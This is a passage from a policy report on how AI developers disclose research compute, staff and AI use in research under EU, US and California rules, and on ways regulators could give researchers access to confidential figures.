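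| Regulator's power to add reporting duties | No express power | Yes, for safety and transparency | Can issue guidance; further powers unclear |

### The six tests applied to the state records

The states require developers to disclose very little about research compute. For the hypothetical developer described earlier, which used 10.7×10^26 operations in a year, the transparency report would show only that the released model took more than 1.0×10^26, or 9% of the total. The developer would not have to publish a report on the unreleased parent model, because that duty begins when a developer makes a model available to others. If the developer used the parent in its own research, it might mention the model in an internal-use summary, but would not have to give its size.

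The states have done better at defining training compute. California and New York use the same wording, and Illinois follows it closely, so a developer could prepare one figure for all three if the states ever asked for it. The states would still need to agree on how to estimate the figure and whether to count synthetic data. On compute, the reports currently show only whether a company is above or below the two thresholds.

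Companies submit internal-use summaries often enough to show a rapid change in how they use AI, but nothing ensures that successive summaries cover the same topics. A company could report the number of its coding agents in one quarter and the safeguards around them in the next, which would leave officials unable to calculate a trend.

California's record begins in January 2026, too late to provide an early baseline. The Department of Technology makes recommendations on the definitions each year, but only the Legislature can adopt them. If it raised the threshold, the record would have the same kind of gaps as under the BIS proposal.

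Anyone can download the transparency reports and use them to compare companies. This is the reports' clearest advantage over the EU's technical files and the answers to the federal survey. Information about internal use, however, goes only to officials.

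## What researchers can find in public today

Researchers outside government depend on what companies publish. Companies publish some documents because a law requires them and others because investors or customers want them. For the newest models, the summaries that the EU requires contain no figures on compute. The best public evidence on research compute comes from company accounts.

### Two EU summaries compared

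xAI put its Grok 4.5 model on the EU market on 14 July 2026, and OpenAI followed with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Both companies filled in the EU's template for training content. The table compares xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) and OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) with the figures that an attribution study would want.

| Field | GPT-6 Astra | Grok 4.5 |
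|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Absent | Absent |
| Training dates | Absent; latest data from 6 August 2026 | Absent; latest data from June 2026 |
| Hardware | Absent | Absent |
| Energy | Absent | Absent |
| Parameters | Absent | Absent |
| Amount of text | Range: over 10 trillion tokens | Range: over 10 trillion tokens |
| Number of images | Range: over 1 billion | Range: over 1 billion |
| Audio and video | Range: over 1 million hours of each | Range: over 1 million hours of each |

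Neither the template nor SB 53 asks for compute, hardware, energy or parameters, so the two companies broke no rule by leaving them out.

Both companies ticked the highest range for every kind of data. Maynard compared 11 early summaries in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* and found that the top range for text had become the norm. Even SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters, falls into it. By the formula C ≈ 6 × P × D, training a model of that size on 10 trillion tokens takes about 1.8×10^23 FLOP. Training a model at California's threshold takes more than 500 times as much compute, but its developer could tick the same range.

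Data cutoffs are only a rough guide to when models were trained. OpenAI gives 6 August as the latest date for GPT-6 Astra's data, which suggests that training ended in the four weeks before release but does not show when it began. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* lists the same cutoff, August 2025, for Claude Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A researcher who measured progress by data cutoffs would conclude that no time had passed between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

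Two other entries are more useful. OpenAI states that GPT-6 Astra is not a modification of an earlier model. Under the Commission's definition, its cumulative training compute should therefore not include a predecessor's main training run. Without this statement, a researcher who obtained the FLOP figure would not know how much of it came from training an earlier model.

The other useful entry concerns synthetic data. OpenAI names GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 among the models that generated training data for GPT-6 Astra. This is direct evidence that older models helped make a newer one, though OpenAI does not say how much data they produced. xAI names only "Grok" and unspecified internal models.

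### How many summaries exist

No official register of the summaries exists, so researchers have had to search for them. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, keeps the fullest list. By 2 December 2026, its *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries, along with 46 models that the lab believed should have one but for which it could find none. The lab gives each summary two grades from A+ to F, one for transparency and one for usefulness.

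For six recent flagship models, the list gives this picture:

| Release | EU summary | Related model with a summary |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Found; C+ for transparency, D+ for usefulness | GPT-5.5 (C+, D+) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Found; not yet graded | Claude Opus 5 (C, D+) |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Not listed | Gemini 3 Pro (C+, C) |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Not listed | Muse Spark (C, D+) |
| Grok 4.7 | Not listed | Grok 4.5 (C, C) |
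| Mistral Large 4 | Not listed | Mistral Large 3 (C, C) |

"Not listed" means that the group counts the model neither as having a summary nor as lacking one, so a summary may still exist. The list also omits the November 2026 flagships, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, whose release dates appear in TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Some new versions may not get their own document. OpenAI says that its disclosures about GPT-6 Astra's data apply to all later releases in that model's life, which could include GPT-6.2 Astra.

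The gaps affect studies that follow one company over time. The group found summaries for Claude Opus 4.7, 4.8, 5 and 5.5, but none for Opus 4.1, 4.5 or 4.6. Anthropic's series therefore starts partway through the acceleration that METR dated from October 2025. OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but apparently not for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Even existing summaries are hard to find. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) describes finding some by accident and finding OpenAI's on a general help page about the AI Act, separate from its model documentation. Maynard found that companies published the same template in five different formats, one of which he had to extract from an application's source code. After his first 11 entries, he searched again provider by provider and found six more.

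The best grades went to small developers of open models, such as the French company Pleias. AI Accountability Lab's review of one leading model, *Claude Opus 5* (2026), gives the summary 56% for transparency and 49% for usefulness. According to the review, Anthropic names only one dataset, Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and does not list the models that generated its synthetic data. An outsider could therefore trace which older models contributed to GPT-6 Astra but not which contributed to Claude Opus 5.

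### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford University run the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies out of 100 on what they publish about a flagship model. The index covers 15 areas, from how a company acquires data to how it monitors a model after release.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the third annual edition, reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40. The project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), gives the average as 41, four points above the first edition's average in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest score in any edition.

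Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* names training compute as one of four topics on which the whole industry is "systemically opaque", along with training data, how people use the models, and the effects of that use. Transparency scores were lower partly because some companies published less about their newest models. Meta, for example, released no technical report for Llama 4.

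The fall from 58 to 40 overstates the change in behaviour, because the Stanford team also changed the test. It added indicators, made several existing ones stricter, and scored four companies for the first time (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI). The four new companies cannot explain the whole fall. If the other nine had still averaged 58, the four would have needed an average of about zero to bring the overall average down to 40. The nine companies disclosed less, lost points under the stricter indicators, or both, and the average does not show which effect was larger.

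How the team collected information may also have affected the scores. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, that submitted their own reports. The team prepared reports for the other six, including Anthropic, Mistral and xAI. A company that submits a report can point to documents that an outsider might miss.

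All the models in this edition, such as OpenAI's o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, came out before the EU's duties began in August 2025. The index is therefore a useful record of how much companies disclosed before the rules took effect, but it does not test what the rules achieved.

### Disclosure before and after the rules

The EU duty to publish a summary had little visible effect for most of its first year. In December 2025, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found no meaningful summaries for OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 or Mistral's newest models. OpenAI and Google had published only very brief descriptions of their training data in the documents accompanying the models. In March 2026, ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab* found summaries from only four providers, all for small or open models.

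The number then rose quickly. The AI Accountability Lab had found 39 summaries by 7 August, five days after the Commission gained the power to fine providers, and 80 by early December.

This timing suggests that the prospect of fines had more effect than the duty itself. xAI's summary for Grok 4.5 supports the same explanation. On the form, xAI answered "No" to the question of whether it had signed the Code of Practice, which includes copyright commitments. Having declined those voluntary commitments, xAI probably published the summary because the law required it.

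In early August, the AI Accountability Lab found a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax. By December, after the Commission's first requests to companies, the list also had summaries from ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent, though it is unclear whether those requests prompted them.

Part of the increase reflects new releases. The group found summaries for 39 of the 59 models on its lists in August (66%) and for 80 of 126 in December (63%), so the share of models with a summary did not grow. The December share also somewhat overstates compliance, because the 80 include old models such as Microsoft's Phi-1 and Phi-2, for which no summary is due until August 2027.

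The rules have therefore made more information public about data sources, but none about compute. The most important recent figure on a flagship model's hardware came from outside the required documents. According to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*, Nvidia's Jensen Huang said on social media, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in an interview, that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs, the type of chip most developers use for training.

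### Estimating compute from public clues

Epoch AI, which keeps public databases of AI models, data centres and chip sales, uses clues like these to estimate undisclosed training runs, including GPT-4.5's. Its upper estimate for GPT-4.5 was 100,000 GPUs, which is consistent with Brockman's remark that GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's first training run on more than 100,000.

The hardware method described earlier gives a rough estimate for GPT-6 Astra. Assume that each of the 100,000 chips has a peak speed of 2.5×10^15 operations per second at 16 bits, which is about right for Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Nobody has said how long the run took, so suppose it lasted between 30 and 150 days. Denain and Wu's utilisation range for pre-training, 15–35%, then gives:

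Low: 10^5 × 30 × 86,400 × 2.5×10^15 × 0.15 ≈ 1.0×10^26 FLOP

High: 10^5 × 150 × 86,400 × 2.5×10^15 × 0.35 ≈ 1.1×10^27 FLOP

The high estimate is almost 12 times the low one. If OpenAI used 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the peak speed of these chips, the high estimate would rise to about 2.3×10^27. Most of the uncertainty comes from the length of the run, which varies fivefold in this calculation. Publishing the number of chip-days would remove the uncertainty about length, and providers that use the EU's Model Documentation Form already record that number.

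Informal statements are also easy to misread. PC Gamer quotes Huang's figure as "~100K+ Nvidia Grace Blackwell NVLink72". A Grace Blackwell NVLink72 is a server rack containing 72 GPUs, so the figure taken literally would mean 7.2 million GPUs. Brockman's version makes clear that the figure refers to GPUs, but a researcher with only Huang's post could have been wrong by a factor of 72.

Analysts can also estimate how many chips a data centre can hold from its electricity supply. They estimate the supply from satellite images and planning documents, then divide it by the power each chip needs. If a chip and its share of the cooling and other equipment use 2 kilowatts, a 200-megawatt site can hold about 100,000 chips. Because a new data centre takes months to build and is hard to hide, outsiders can see growth in capacity before a company announces the model it trains there.

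Researchers cannot see how a company uses its computing capacity. It may use a site to train a model for three months and serve customers for the other nine, with the site drawing similar amounts of power throughout. Rented capacity is also hard to assign to one developer, as it is in the BIS cluster reports. Anthropic, for example, has large contracts with Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceXAI and several others.

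### Test scores and training curves

Companies publish far more about what their models can do than about how they made them. The 2025 index found that most disclose evaluations of capabilities and risks, but often with little explanation of the evaluation methods. Even well-documented results become less useful once models score near the maximum. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. A successor could be much more capable and score almost the same, so an attribution study would need harder tests to measure the difference.

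Researchers also need to track revisions. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and changed it six days later. The new version clarifies which alignment evaluations OpenAI built after training and how one of them related to the training. These details matter because a model can do well on a test that resembles its training without having improved more generally.

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published some of the company's internal training curves, according to Elbadil's *حرب النماذج المتقدمة تشتعل* (2026). He also urged other developers to adopt a shared measure based on perplexity, which indicates how poorly a model predicts a text. Perplexity has no fixed maximum score that models quickly reach, so it could help track progress over a longer period. If a curve also showed how much compute the developer used at each point, researchers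 could compare two models at equal compute and attribute the difference to better methods or data. Companies would have to test their models on the same text, because perplexity depends on how predictable the text is.

### Company accounts

A company that sells shares publicly has to publish its finances, which for an AI developer include spending on compute. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its planned New York listing, on 26 October 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) used the filing to estimate how much of Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure went to serving customers and how much went to everything else.

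| Use of compute | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion | 2.3-fold |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion | 5.4-fold |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion | 4.9-fold |
| **Total** | **$2.33 billion** | **$8.95 billion** | **3.8-fold** |

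In the last two rows, research compute seems to have grown faster than the total, so an analyst who knew only the total would underestimate growth in the compute input. With *a* at one half, that mistake would make the estimate of M, the multiplier from AI assistance, 29% too high. The cost of free access is uncertain but makes only a modest difference. Depending on its true size in each period, the remainder grew between about 4.5-fold and 5.5-fold.

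These figures also bear on the dispute between METR and Tadepalli over whether compute explains Anthropic's acceleration. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, reports that the company's spending rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The 3.8-fold rise in the table is close to the long-run rate of 4x per year, so total compute spending did not grow unusually fast while Anthropic's progress accelerated. This favours METR. However, the share going to training, research and internal use rose from about 52% to 66%, which favours Tadepalli. To decide between them, a researcher would need the same breakdown for 2023 and 2024, which would show whether research compute had always grown this fast.

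Even then, the research figure would include the compute that Anthropic uses to run Claude for its own staff. To take an invented example, if this internal use took 5% of the $1.20 billion in 2025 and 30% of the $5.93 billion in 2026, spending on training and experiments would have grown 3.6-fold instead of 4.9-fold, and the estimate of M would be 36% higher. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it decides the split, so outsiders cannot work out the real percentages.

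Spending is also an imperfect measure of computation. Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and the filing does not give the share of each. It buys most capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and adds short-term rentals, which usually cost more per unit. In a quarter with many such rentals, spending could rise faster than the number of operations. The company pays for capacity once it becomes available, whether or not its researchers use it fully.

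Accounts are more informative about the weight of compute, *a*, which depends on how a company divides its research spending between chips and people. Epoch AI has compiled these costs for three developers:

| Company and period | R&D compute | All staff | Compute as a share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.9 billion | 59% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $48 million | 75% |
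| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $72 million | 72% |

The Anthropic figures come from press reports that predate its IPO filing. Those reports put its 2025 revenue at $4.5 billion, close to the $4.6 billion that Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) later reported from the filing. This is some reason to trust their cost figures as well.

The percentages are probably too low as estimates of *a*, because the staff costs include pay for salespeople, lawyers and others who do no research. If half of Anthropic's staff costs were for research, compute's share would be 74%. For the hypothetical company whose research compute tripled, M would be 0.75 with the first percentage and 0.42 with the second. A separate line for research salaries in the accounts would remove this uncertainty.

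Company financial accounts have two advantages over the documents that AI laws require. Listed companies in the United States report every quarter, and investors may sue a company that materially misstates its spending. The main weakness is coverage. OpenAI has postponed its listing to 2027, and the accounts of Google and Meta, which are already listed, cover much larger businesses in which AI research is only one part.

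New contracts will make Anthropic's figures harder to interpret. According to Tom's Hardware, its agreement with SpaceXAI will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. That is $9.3 billion a quarter, almost as much as the company spent on all its compute in the third quarter of 2026. Its compute spending could nearly double within a few months. Unless Anthropic discloses more than it does now, outsiders will not know how much of the new capacity goes to experiments, customers, or Claude's own work on the next model.

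## How confidential reports could be opened to researchers

Regulators could obtain some of the figures that company accounts leave out, but confidentiality rules restrict what they can pass on. Statistical agencies face a similar problem, but they have given economists access to confidential business records for decades. Some of their methods would work for AI data, but others need records from thousands of companies, and BIS expected its rule to cover at most 15.

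### The legal barriers

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else who helps apply the Act to keep business secrets confidential. The duty also protects national security and the enforcement of the Act, according to the European Commission's *Recital 167*. The Commission might therefore withhold a figure even if the company that supplied it did not object.

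The EU's access-to-documents law, Regulation 1049/2001, lets people in the EU request documents that the Commission holds. The Commission must refuse a request if release would harm a company's commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. A researcher could argue that understanding the causes of AI progress is such an interest, but arguments this general rarely succeed.

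The law covers only existing documents, so researchers cannot use it to obtain a form that the AI Office never requested or to make the Office calculate a new total. A document released to one person is in effect public, so the Commission cannot use the law to give a research team conditional access.

Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that a company can often block disclosure under Article 78 merely by asserting that something is confidential. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) partly answers this criticism. In proceedings that could lead to a fine, the Commission may make a company justify each claim of secrecy, and may treat the material as non-confidential if the company fails. The Commission may also disclose a genuine secret for an overriding interest, after giving the company a week to object. These powers do not extend to files that the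 AI Office obtains in routine supervision.

In the United States, section 705(d) of the Defense Production Act bars BIS from publishing or disclosing survey answers unless the President finds that withholding them is contrary to the national defense. This exception is broader than it sounds because, according to the Federal Register notice, the Act defines national defense to include homeland security and treats the international competitiveness of American industry as part of its ability to support defense. A president who wanted outside research on AI progress could probably make the finding, but the current administration, which has reportedly halted public reports on what leading models can do, seems unlikely to do so.

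California's SB 53 exempts the summaries of internal-use risks from the state's Public Records Act. This removes the public's right to demand the summaries but does not itself forbid the state to release them. SB 53 also limits staff access to those who need to know, which is a stricter barrier. Under the Public Records Act, an agency that shows an exempt record to one member of the public generally loses the right to withhold it from others, so the state could not informally give access to just one university team. The Legislature could create a procedure for researchers by amending SB 53.

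The regimes also differ in what they allow short of full release:

| | EU technical files | US survey answers | California's internal-use summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregates | Probably allowed if nobody can work out a company's figure | Probably allowed on the same condition; BIS has published combined results for other industries | No rule for or against |
| Contracted researchers | Allowed for supervisory tasks, under the same duty of confidentiality | No express provision | Only if they count as staff with a need to know |
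| Release after a delay | No date on which secrecy ends | No date on which secrecy ends | No date on which secrecy ends |

Article 78 also makes delayed release harder, because it requires authorities to delete data once they no longer need it for the purpose they collected it for. Under the Code of Practice, providers keep old versions of their forms for ten years, so they could still have the figures after the AI Office had deleted its copies.

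### Why a total can reveal one company's figure

Disclosure control is the set of methods that statistical agencies use to publish totals without revealing any one respondent's figures. Agencies have to assume that some readers are competitors who can subtract their own figures from a total.

Suppose three developers use 50, 30 and 5 units of research compute, and an agency publishes the total of 85. The second developer can subtract its own 30 and learn that the other two used 55 together, so the largest used at most 55. That estimate is within 10% of the true figure of 50.

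A standard test, known as the p% rule, blocks a total if a respondent could estimate another's figure to within a set percentage. If that percentage is 15%, the condition for publishing is:

T − x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0.15 × x₁

T is the total, x₁ is the largest figure and x₂ is the second largest. The left side is the sum of all the smaller companies' figures, which is the error in the second company's estimate. Here it is 5, which is less than 7.5 (15% of 50), so the total fails.

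A fourth developer with 2.5 units would bring the left side up to 7.5, and the total would just pass the test. But the test assumes that each company knows only its own figure. If the smallest of the original three disclosed its 5 units in a stock-market filing, the second-largest developer could calculate 85 − 30 − 5 and learn that the largest developer's figure is 50. An agency will find it harder to publish totals safely as companies disclose more in their accounts.

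Even a total that passed the test would be poor data for an attribution study. If the largest developer doubled its compute from 50 to 100 and the others stayed the same, the total would rise from 85 to 135, or 1.59-fold. If that developer's progress doubled while its staff grew 1.5-fold, as in the earlier hypothetical case, M with *a* at one half would be 1.33 using the developer's own compute growth and 1.68 using growth in the total.

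When a figure fails the confidentiality test because it would expose a company's data, some statistical agencies still publish it if the company agrees. This could work for AI because only one or two companies might need to agree, but each of them could block publication.

### How researchers reach other confidential data

The US Census Bureau and other federal agencies let economists study individual company records in about 30 research data centres, many of them at universities. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, gives researchers access to microdata (records on individual companies or people). Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a law on online platforms, sets up a newer scheme for research access.

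| | US research data centres | Eurostat | DSA Article 40, non-public data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves a project | The agencies that supply the data | Eurostat, with the consent of the national office that supplied the data | The regulator in the country where the platform is established |
| Who holds the data | The agencies | Eurostat | The platform |
| How researchers work | In a secure room or over an approved remote connection | With partly anonymised files, or in a secure environment for more detailed ones | On terms that the regulator sets for each request |
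| Check on results | Staff review them before release | Staff review results from the more detailed files | Depends on the terms |

The American centres have the strongest record. The economists John Haltiwanger, Ron Jarmin and Javier Miranda used census records to show that young companies, rather than small ones as such, create a disproportionate share of new jobs. Researchers who use Census data often wait many months for approval, and they take a lifelong oath of confidentiality that they can go to prison for breaking.

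Eurostat approves the research organisation first and then the project. Researchers have used its business data, including a large survey on innovation, for many comparisons between countries, though with gaps where a national office withheld consent. Eurostat also produces partly anonymised files, but this approach would be little use for AI compute reports, because a company with 100,000 chips would be identifiable even without its name.

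Article 40 is the closest parallel to AI, because the data belong to a few powerful technology companies that did not choose to share them. The Weizenbaum Institute, a German research centre, explains that Article 40 can cover internal documentation as well as data on users. Applicants must belong to a research institution and be independent of commercial interests, according to the European Commission's *What is the Digital Services Act (DSA)?* HAKOM's *Verified Researchers and Data Access* explains that they must also disclose their funding and commit to publishing their results. The regulator decides the technical and legal arrangements for access, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission details procedures for researchers to access data from major platforms*.

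The scheme started slowly. The DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026) describes a team that applied for TikTok data on the day the portal opened, 28 October 2025. Two of its members had taken part in a pilot on data access. The team applied through the Dutch regulator, and the Irish regulator, which is responsible for TikTok, refused the application on 19 February 2026. The application failed on five of seven counts, including proof of independence and of data security.

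*First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reports that researchers had filed almost 50 requests by 20 May, but none had obtained access. The Commission and national regulators had met the platforms on 19 May to help launch the first requests, according to *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (European Commission, 2026).

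Leaving the decision to companies has its own problems. Under Article 40's separate procedure for publicly visible data, platforms vet researchers themselves. According to conference notes on snurb.info, X rejected about three-quarters of applications, while TikTok approved about three-quarters.

OpenAI will soon come under Article 40. The Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine on 31 August 2026 and gave it until the end of December to comply, according to *EU subjects ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox to stricter oversight under Digital Services Act* (Erkul Dayanc, 2026). Researchers could then apply for internal data, but only to study the risks listed in the DSA, such as illegal content and harm to minors. A request for data on OpenAI's research compute would be hard to justify on those grounds.

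The American centres work partly because the agencies already hold the data in a standard format and know what each field means. Under Article 40, the platform has to produce the data for each project. AI regulators are closer to the Article 40 situation, because EU providers keep their own forms. Giving researchers a right of access would achieve little until a regulator had collected the same items from every company.

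### Four routes for AI data

An agency could carry out the study itself and publish only its conclusions. Its staff could use each company's exact figures and ask the company about anything odd, such as a sudden change in how it counts compute. This approach needs the least legal change and creates no new copies of the data. Its main drawback is the lack of independent checking, without which the agency might present one side of a dispute like the one between METR and Tadepalli as a finding. To reduce this problem, the agency could publish its code and let outsiders submit programs for its staff to run on the real data.

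Companies could object that even the conclusions reveal secrets, and the formula shows that they would have a point. If an agency published M = 1.33 for the hypothetical company, anyone who knew how much its progress and staff had grown could solve for its compute:

C = E² / (M × L) = 4 / (1.33 × 1.5) ≈ 2.0

Good research practice makes this worse. A careful study reports M for several values of *a*, but two such results are enough to reveal the growth in compute even if staff numbers are secret. For the case in which compute tripled, M was 1.09 with *a* at one third and 0.89 with *a* at one half:

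C = E × (1.09 / 0.89)² = 2 × 1.5 ≈ 3.0

The agency could publish rounded values or ranges instead. It could also reply that this calculation reveals only the growth in a company's compute, not the amount.

A secure room would let several outside teams test rival models on the same figures. They could try different elasticities, or count the chips that run coding assistants under a different input, and see which conclusions still hold. Readers would still have to trust people who had seen the data, but those people would not have to agree with each other or with the agency. The usual rules for checking results would need to change, because almost any table about five companies would fail the 15% test.

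An attribution study needs no model weights, source code or security plans, so an agency could copy a few dozen numbers per company to a computer with no network connection and leave the rest of the files elsewhere. This would address the security objection that a room containing every developer's plans would attract spies.

The Commission has already accepted a comparable arrangement for trade secrets. If it proposes to fine a provider, the provider's outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may normally read the whole case file without redactions, including documents from other companies. The European Commission regulation requires them to sign terms of disclosure and lets the Commission allow some or all documents to be read only on its premises. If they join the provider or a competitor within three years of the investigation, they must report it. Researchers could not claim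 the same right, because this access exists to let the provider defend itself, but the safeguards would work well for researchers' access too.

Delayed release would give researchers the most freedom, because anyone could use the exact figures, combine them with other evidence and publish everything. The delay would also address much of the trade-secret objection. If a company's research compute triples each year, a two-year-old figure is a ninth of the current one. Some information stays sensitive for longer, such as how a company divides its compute between experiments and final training runs, so an agency might release totals earlier than breakdowns.

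Delaying the release of the data would also delay the results. With a two-year delay, outsiders could not have checked METR's finding until well after the decisions that depended on it. Delay matters much less for a historical baseline. The answers to BIS's January 2024 survey are now almost three years old, and any compute figures in them would help researchers more than they would help competitors.

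Growth indices suit the formula best because C, L and E are all ratios to a starting year. An agency could set each company's research compute to 100 in 2025 and publish only how the index changed. Researchers could still calculate M for a given value of *a*. The agency could also publish compute's share of research spending, which researchers use to estimate *a*, without revealing the size of the budget.

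An index would have to name the company, because researchers need to match the company's compute to its models' test results. If the company's compute became known for any one year, readers could calculate it for all the other years. Outsiders also could not tell whether a jump in the index came from new chips or a new counting method unless the agency published changes to how it counts compute.

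Publishing growth as a range would protect companies further, but the ranges would have to be narrow. For the hypothetical company, a compute growth range of 2.0 to 2.5 gives an M between 1.07 and 1.33, so AI assistance appears to have helped. A range of 2.5 to 3.0 gives an M between 0.89 and 1.07, which leaves even the direction of the effect uncertain.

Companies could still object that competitors would respond to a rapid rise in the index by buying more chips. Listed developers already give investors quarterly figures that let competitors draw similar conclusions, so the added harm would fall mainly on private companies. Publishing the index annually, with a six-month delay, would reduce that harm, although a year is a long interval for studying sudden acceleration. The most useful arrangement would probably be to publish the indices for everyone and let a few teams check the agency's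 calculations in a secure room.

### Whether the scientific panel could do the work

The EU already has a group of outside experts who can see confidential files: the AI Act's scientific panel, which advises the AI Office on general-purpose models. The Commission appointed the panel's 60 members in June 2026 for two-year terms, according to *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (European Commission, 2026).

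The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) lets the panel seek information from a provider in the following steps:

1. The member leading a task, called the rapporteur, wins the support of at least a third of the panel, or 20 members if all 60 seats are filled.
2. The rapporteur shows that the task is impossible without the information and that the request goes no further than necessary.
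3. The AI Office decides within two weeks of receiving a complete request, weighing the need for the information against the protection of trade secrets.
4. If the AI Office agrees, the Commission may send the provider a formal request.
5. The rapporteur promises to use the answers only for the stated purpose and describes how the team will protect them.
6. The rapporteur and the contributors, normally two, receive access for a limited time.

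An attribution study would have to fit one of the panel's tasks, most plausibly advising on systemic risk, which includes loss of control. The panel could then ask several providers for training compute, chip-days and evaluation results, and estimate how fast algorithms were improving at each company. Requests for staff numbers and spending would be harder to justify as necessary.

Publication would be less of an obstacle. The secretariat must publish the panel's opinions unless doing so would disclose business secrets or harm the EU's strategic interests. An opinion could probably include growth ranges and a description of the method, but other researchers could not access the underlying figures.

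Resources are a bigger limitation. METR spent 11 weeks inside one company, while three panel members would have to study several companies alongside their ordinary jobs. The Commission pays them for tasks the AI Office requests, but the regulation does not provide pay for work they start themselves. Members also cannot have contracts with AI providers that could affect their independence, which could exclude some of the people with the most experience of how these companies do research.

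The Commission can also appoint panel members to evaluate a model on its behalf. They may then have the same access as the provider's employees, including to the computers that host the model. They might be able to see how heavily a company's researchers use the model, which no EU form records. But the Commission can order an evaluation only to check compliance or investigate systemic risks, and the panel members may not keep the data for a later study. To track researchers' use of AI from year to year, the panel would have to justify its access again each time.

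## What additional disclosure would be needed

A secure room or an expert panel helps only if the regulator holds the right figures. None of the three regimes requires developers to report their total research compute, their research staff or how much they use AI in research. Developers could report these figures in a short quarterly return.

The return would cover the whole company rather than one model, so that failed experiments and unreleased models count. A company would have to file once its research compute exceeded 10^26 operations in 12 months. If it later fell below that level, it would keep filing for two more years, because a company that drops out leaves a gap in the data. Six items would be enough:

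| Item | Nearest item already collected | Likely burden | Commercial or security risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute, divided by use | Training compute and chip-days for each model, in EU files | Moderate, mostly from classifying jobs | High |
| Research and engineering staff | Employment, in BIS surveys of other industries | Low | Low for totals, higher for individual pay |
| AI use in research, by task | Description of a model's use in developing other models, under the EU Code | Moderate | Moderate |
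| Research spending | Accounts of listed companies | Low | Moderate |
| Start and end dates of major runs | Length of training, in EU files | Low | High until release, then low |
| Compute needed for a fixed level of performance | Training compute and test results, in EU files | High if the developer has to train extra models | Low to moderate |

### Compute, divided by use

For each type of chip, the developer would report the chip-hours it used in the quarter and estimate how many operations the chips performed. It would divide both figures among five uses:

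- final training: runs that produce a model for release, for internal use or for distillation into another model
- experiments: all other research runs, including evaluations and failed runs
- synthetic data: generating training data, including data the developer discards
- internal AI use: running models that help the company's own staff
- customer service: running models for paying customers and free users

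Some jobs could fit two of these uses, so the form would need rules for classifying them. For example, if a coding agent launches an experiment, the chips running the agent would count as internal AI use and those running the experiment as experiments. This rule works even if no human reads the results, a case that the EU's exclusion of exploratory research does not clearly cover.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose a similar breakdown. They expect frontier companies to track compute closely already, because they have to control costs and reserve hardware months ahead. The extra work would lie in sorting jobs into categories, which software could do by tagging each job as it enters the cluster. Anthropic has done something close to this on a small scale. For one week in July 2026, it calculated that about 6% of its AI research and development compute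 went to safety work, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*

The trade-secret objection is strongest for this item. Chan and colleagues rate its sensitivity as high because the figures show how much compute a company has and how productively it uses it. A competitor that saw compute shift from experiments to final training could guess that a new model was coming. Companies would therefore need to file the breakdown confidentially, and researchers would get it through secure access or after a delay.

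### Staff and spending

The staff figure would be in full-time equivalents, so an engineer who spends half her time on research counts as 0.5. Chan and colleagues would leave out business and legal staff and people who build products on top of existing models. Engineers who review code written by AI should still be counted, since otherwise a company would seem to lose researchers as their jobs changed. Contractors belong on a separate line, because a company can replace employees with contractors without changing how much work people do.

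Personnel departments already have these numbers, and outsiders can estimate some of them from sites such as LinkedIn. Companies would not have to include individual salaries in the return, which Chan and colleagues consider more sensitive.

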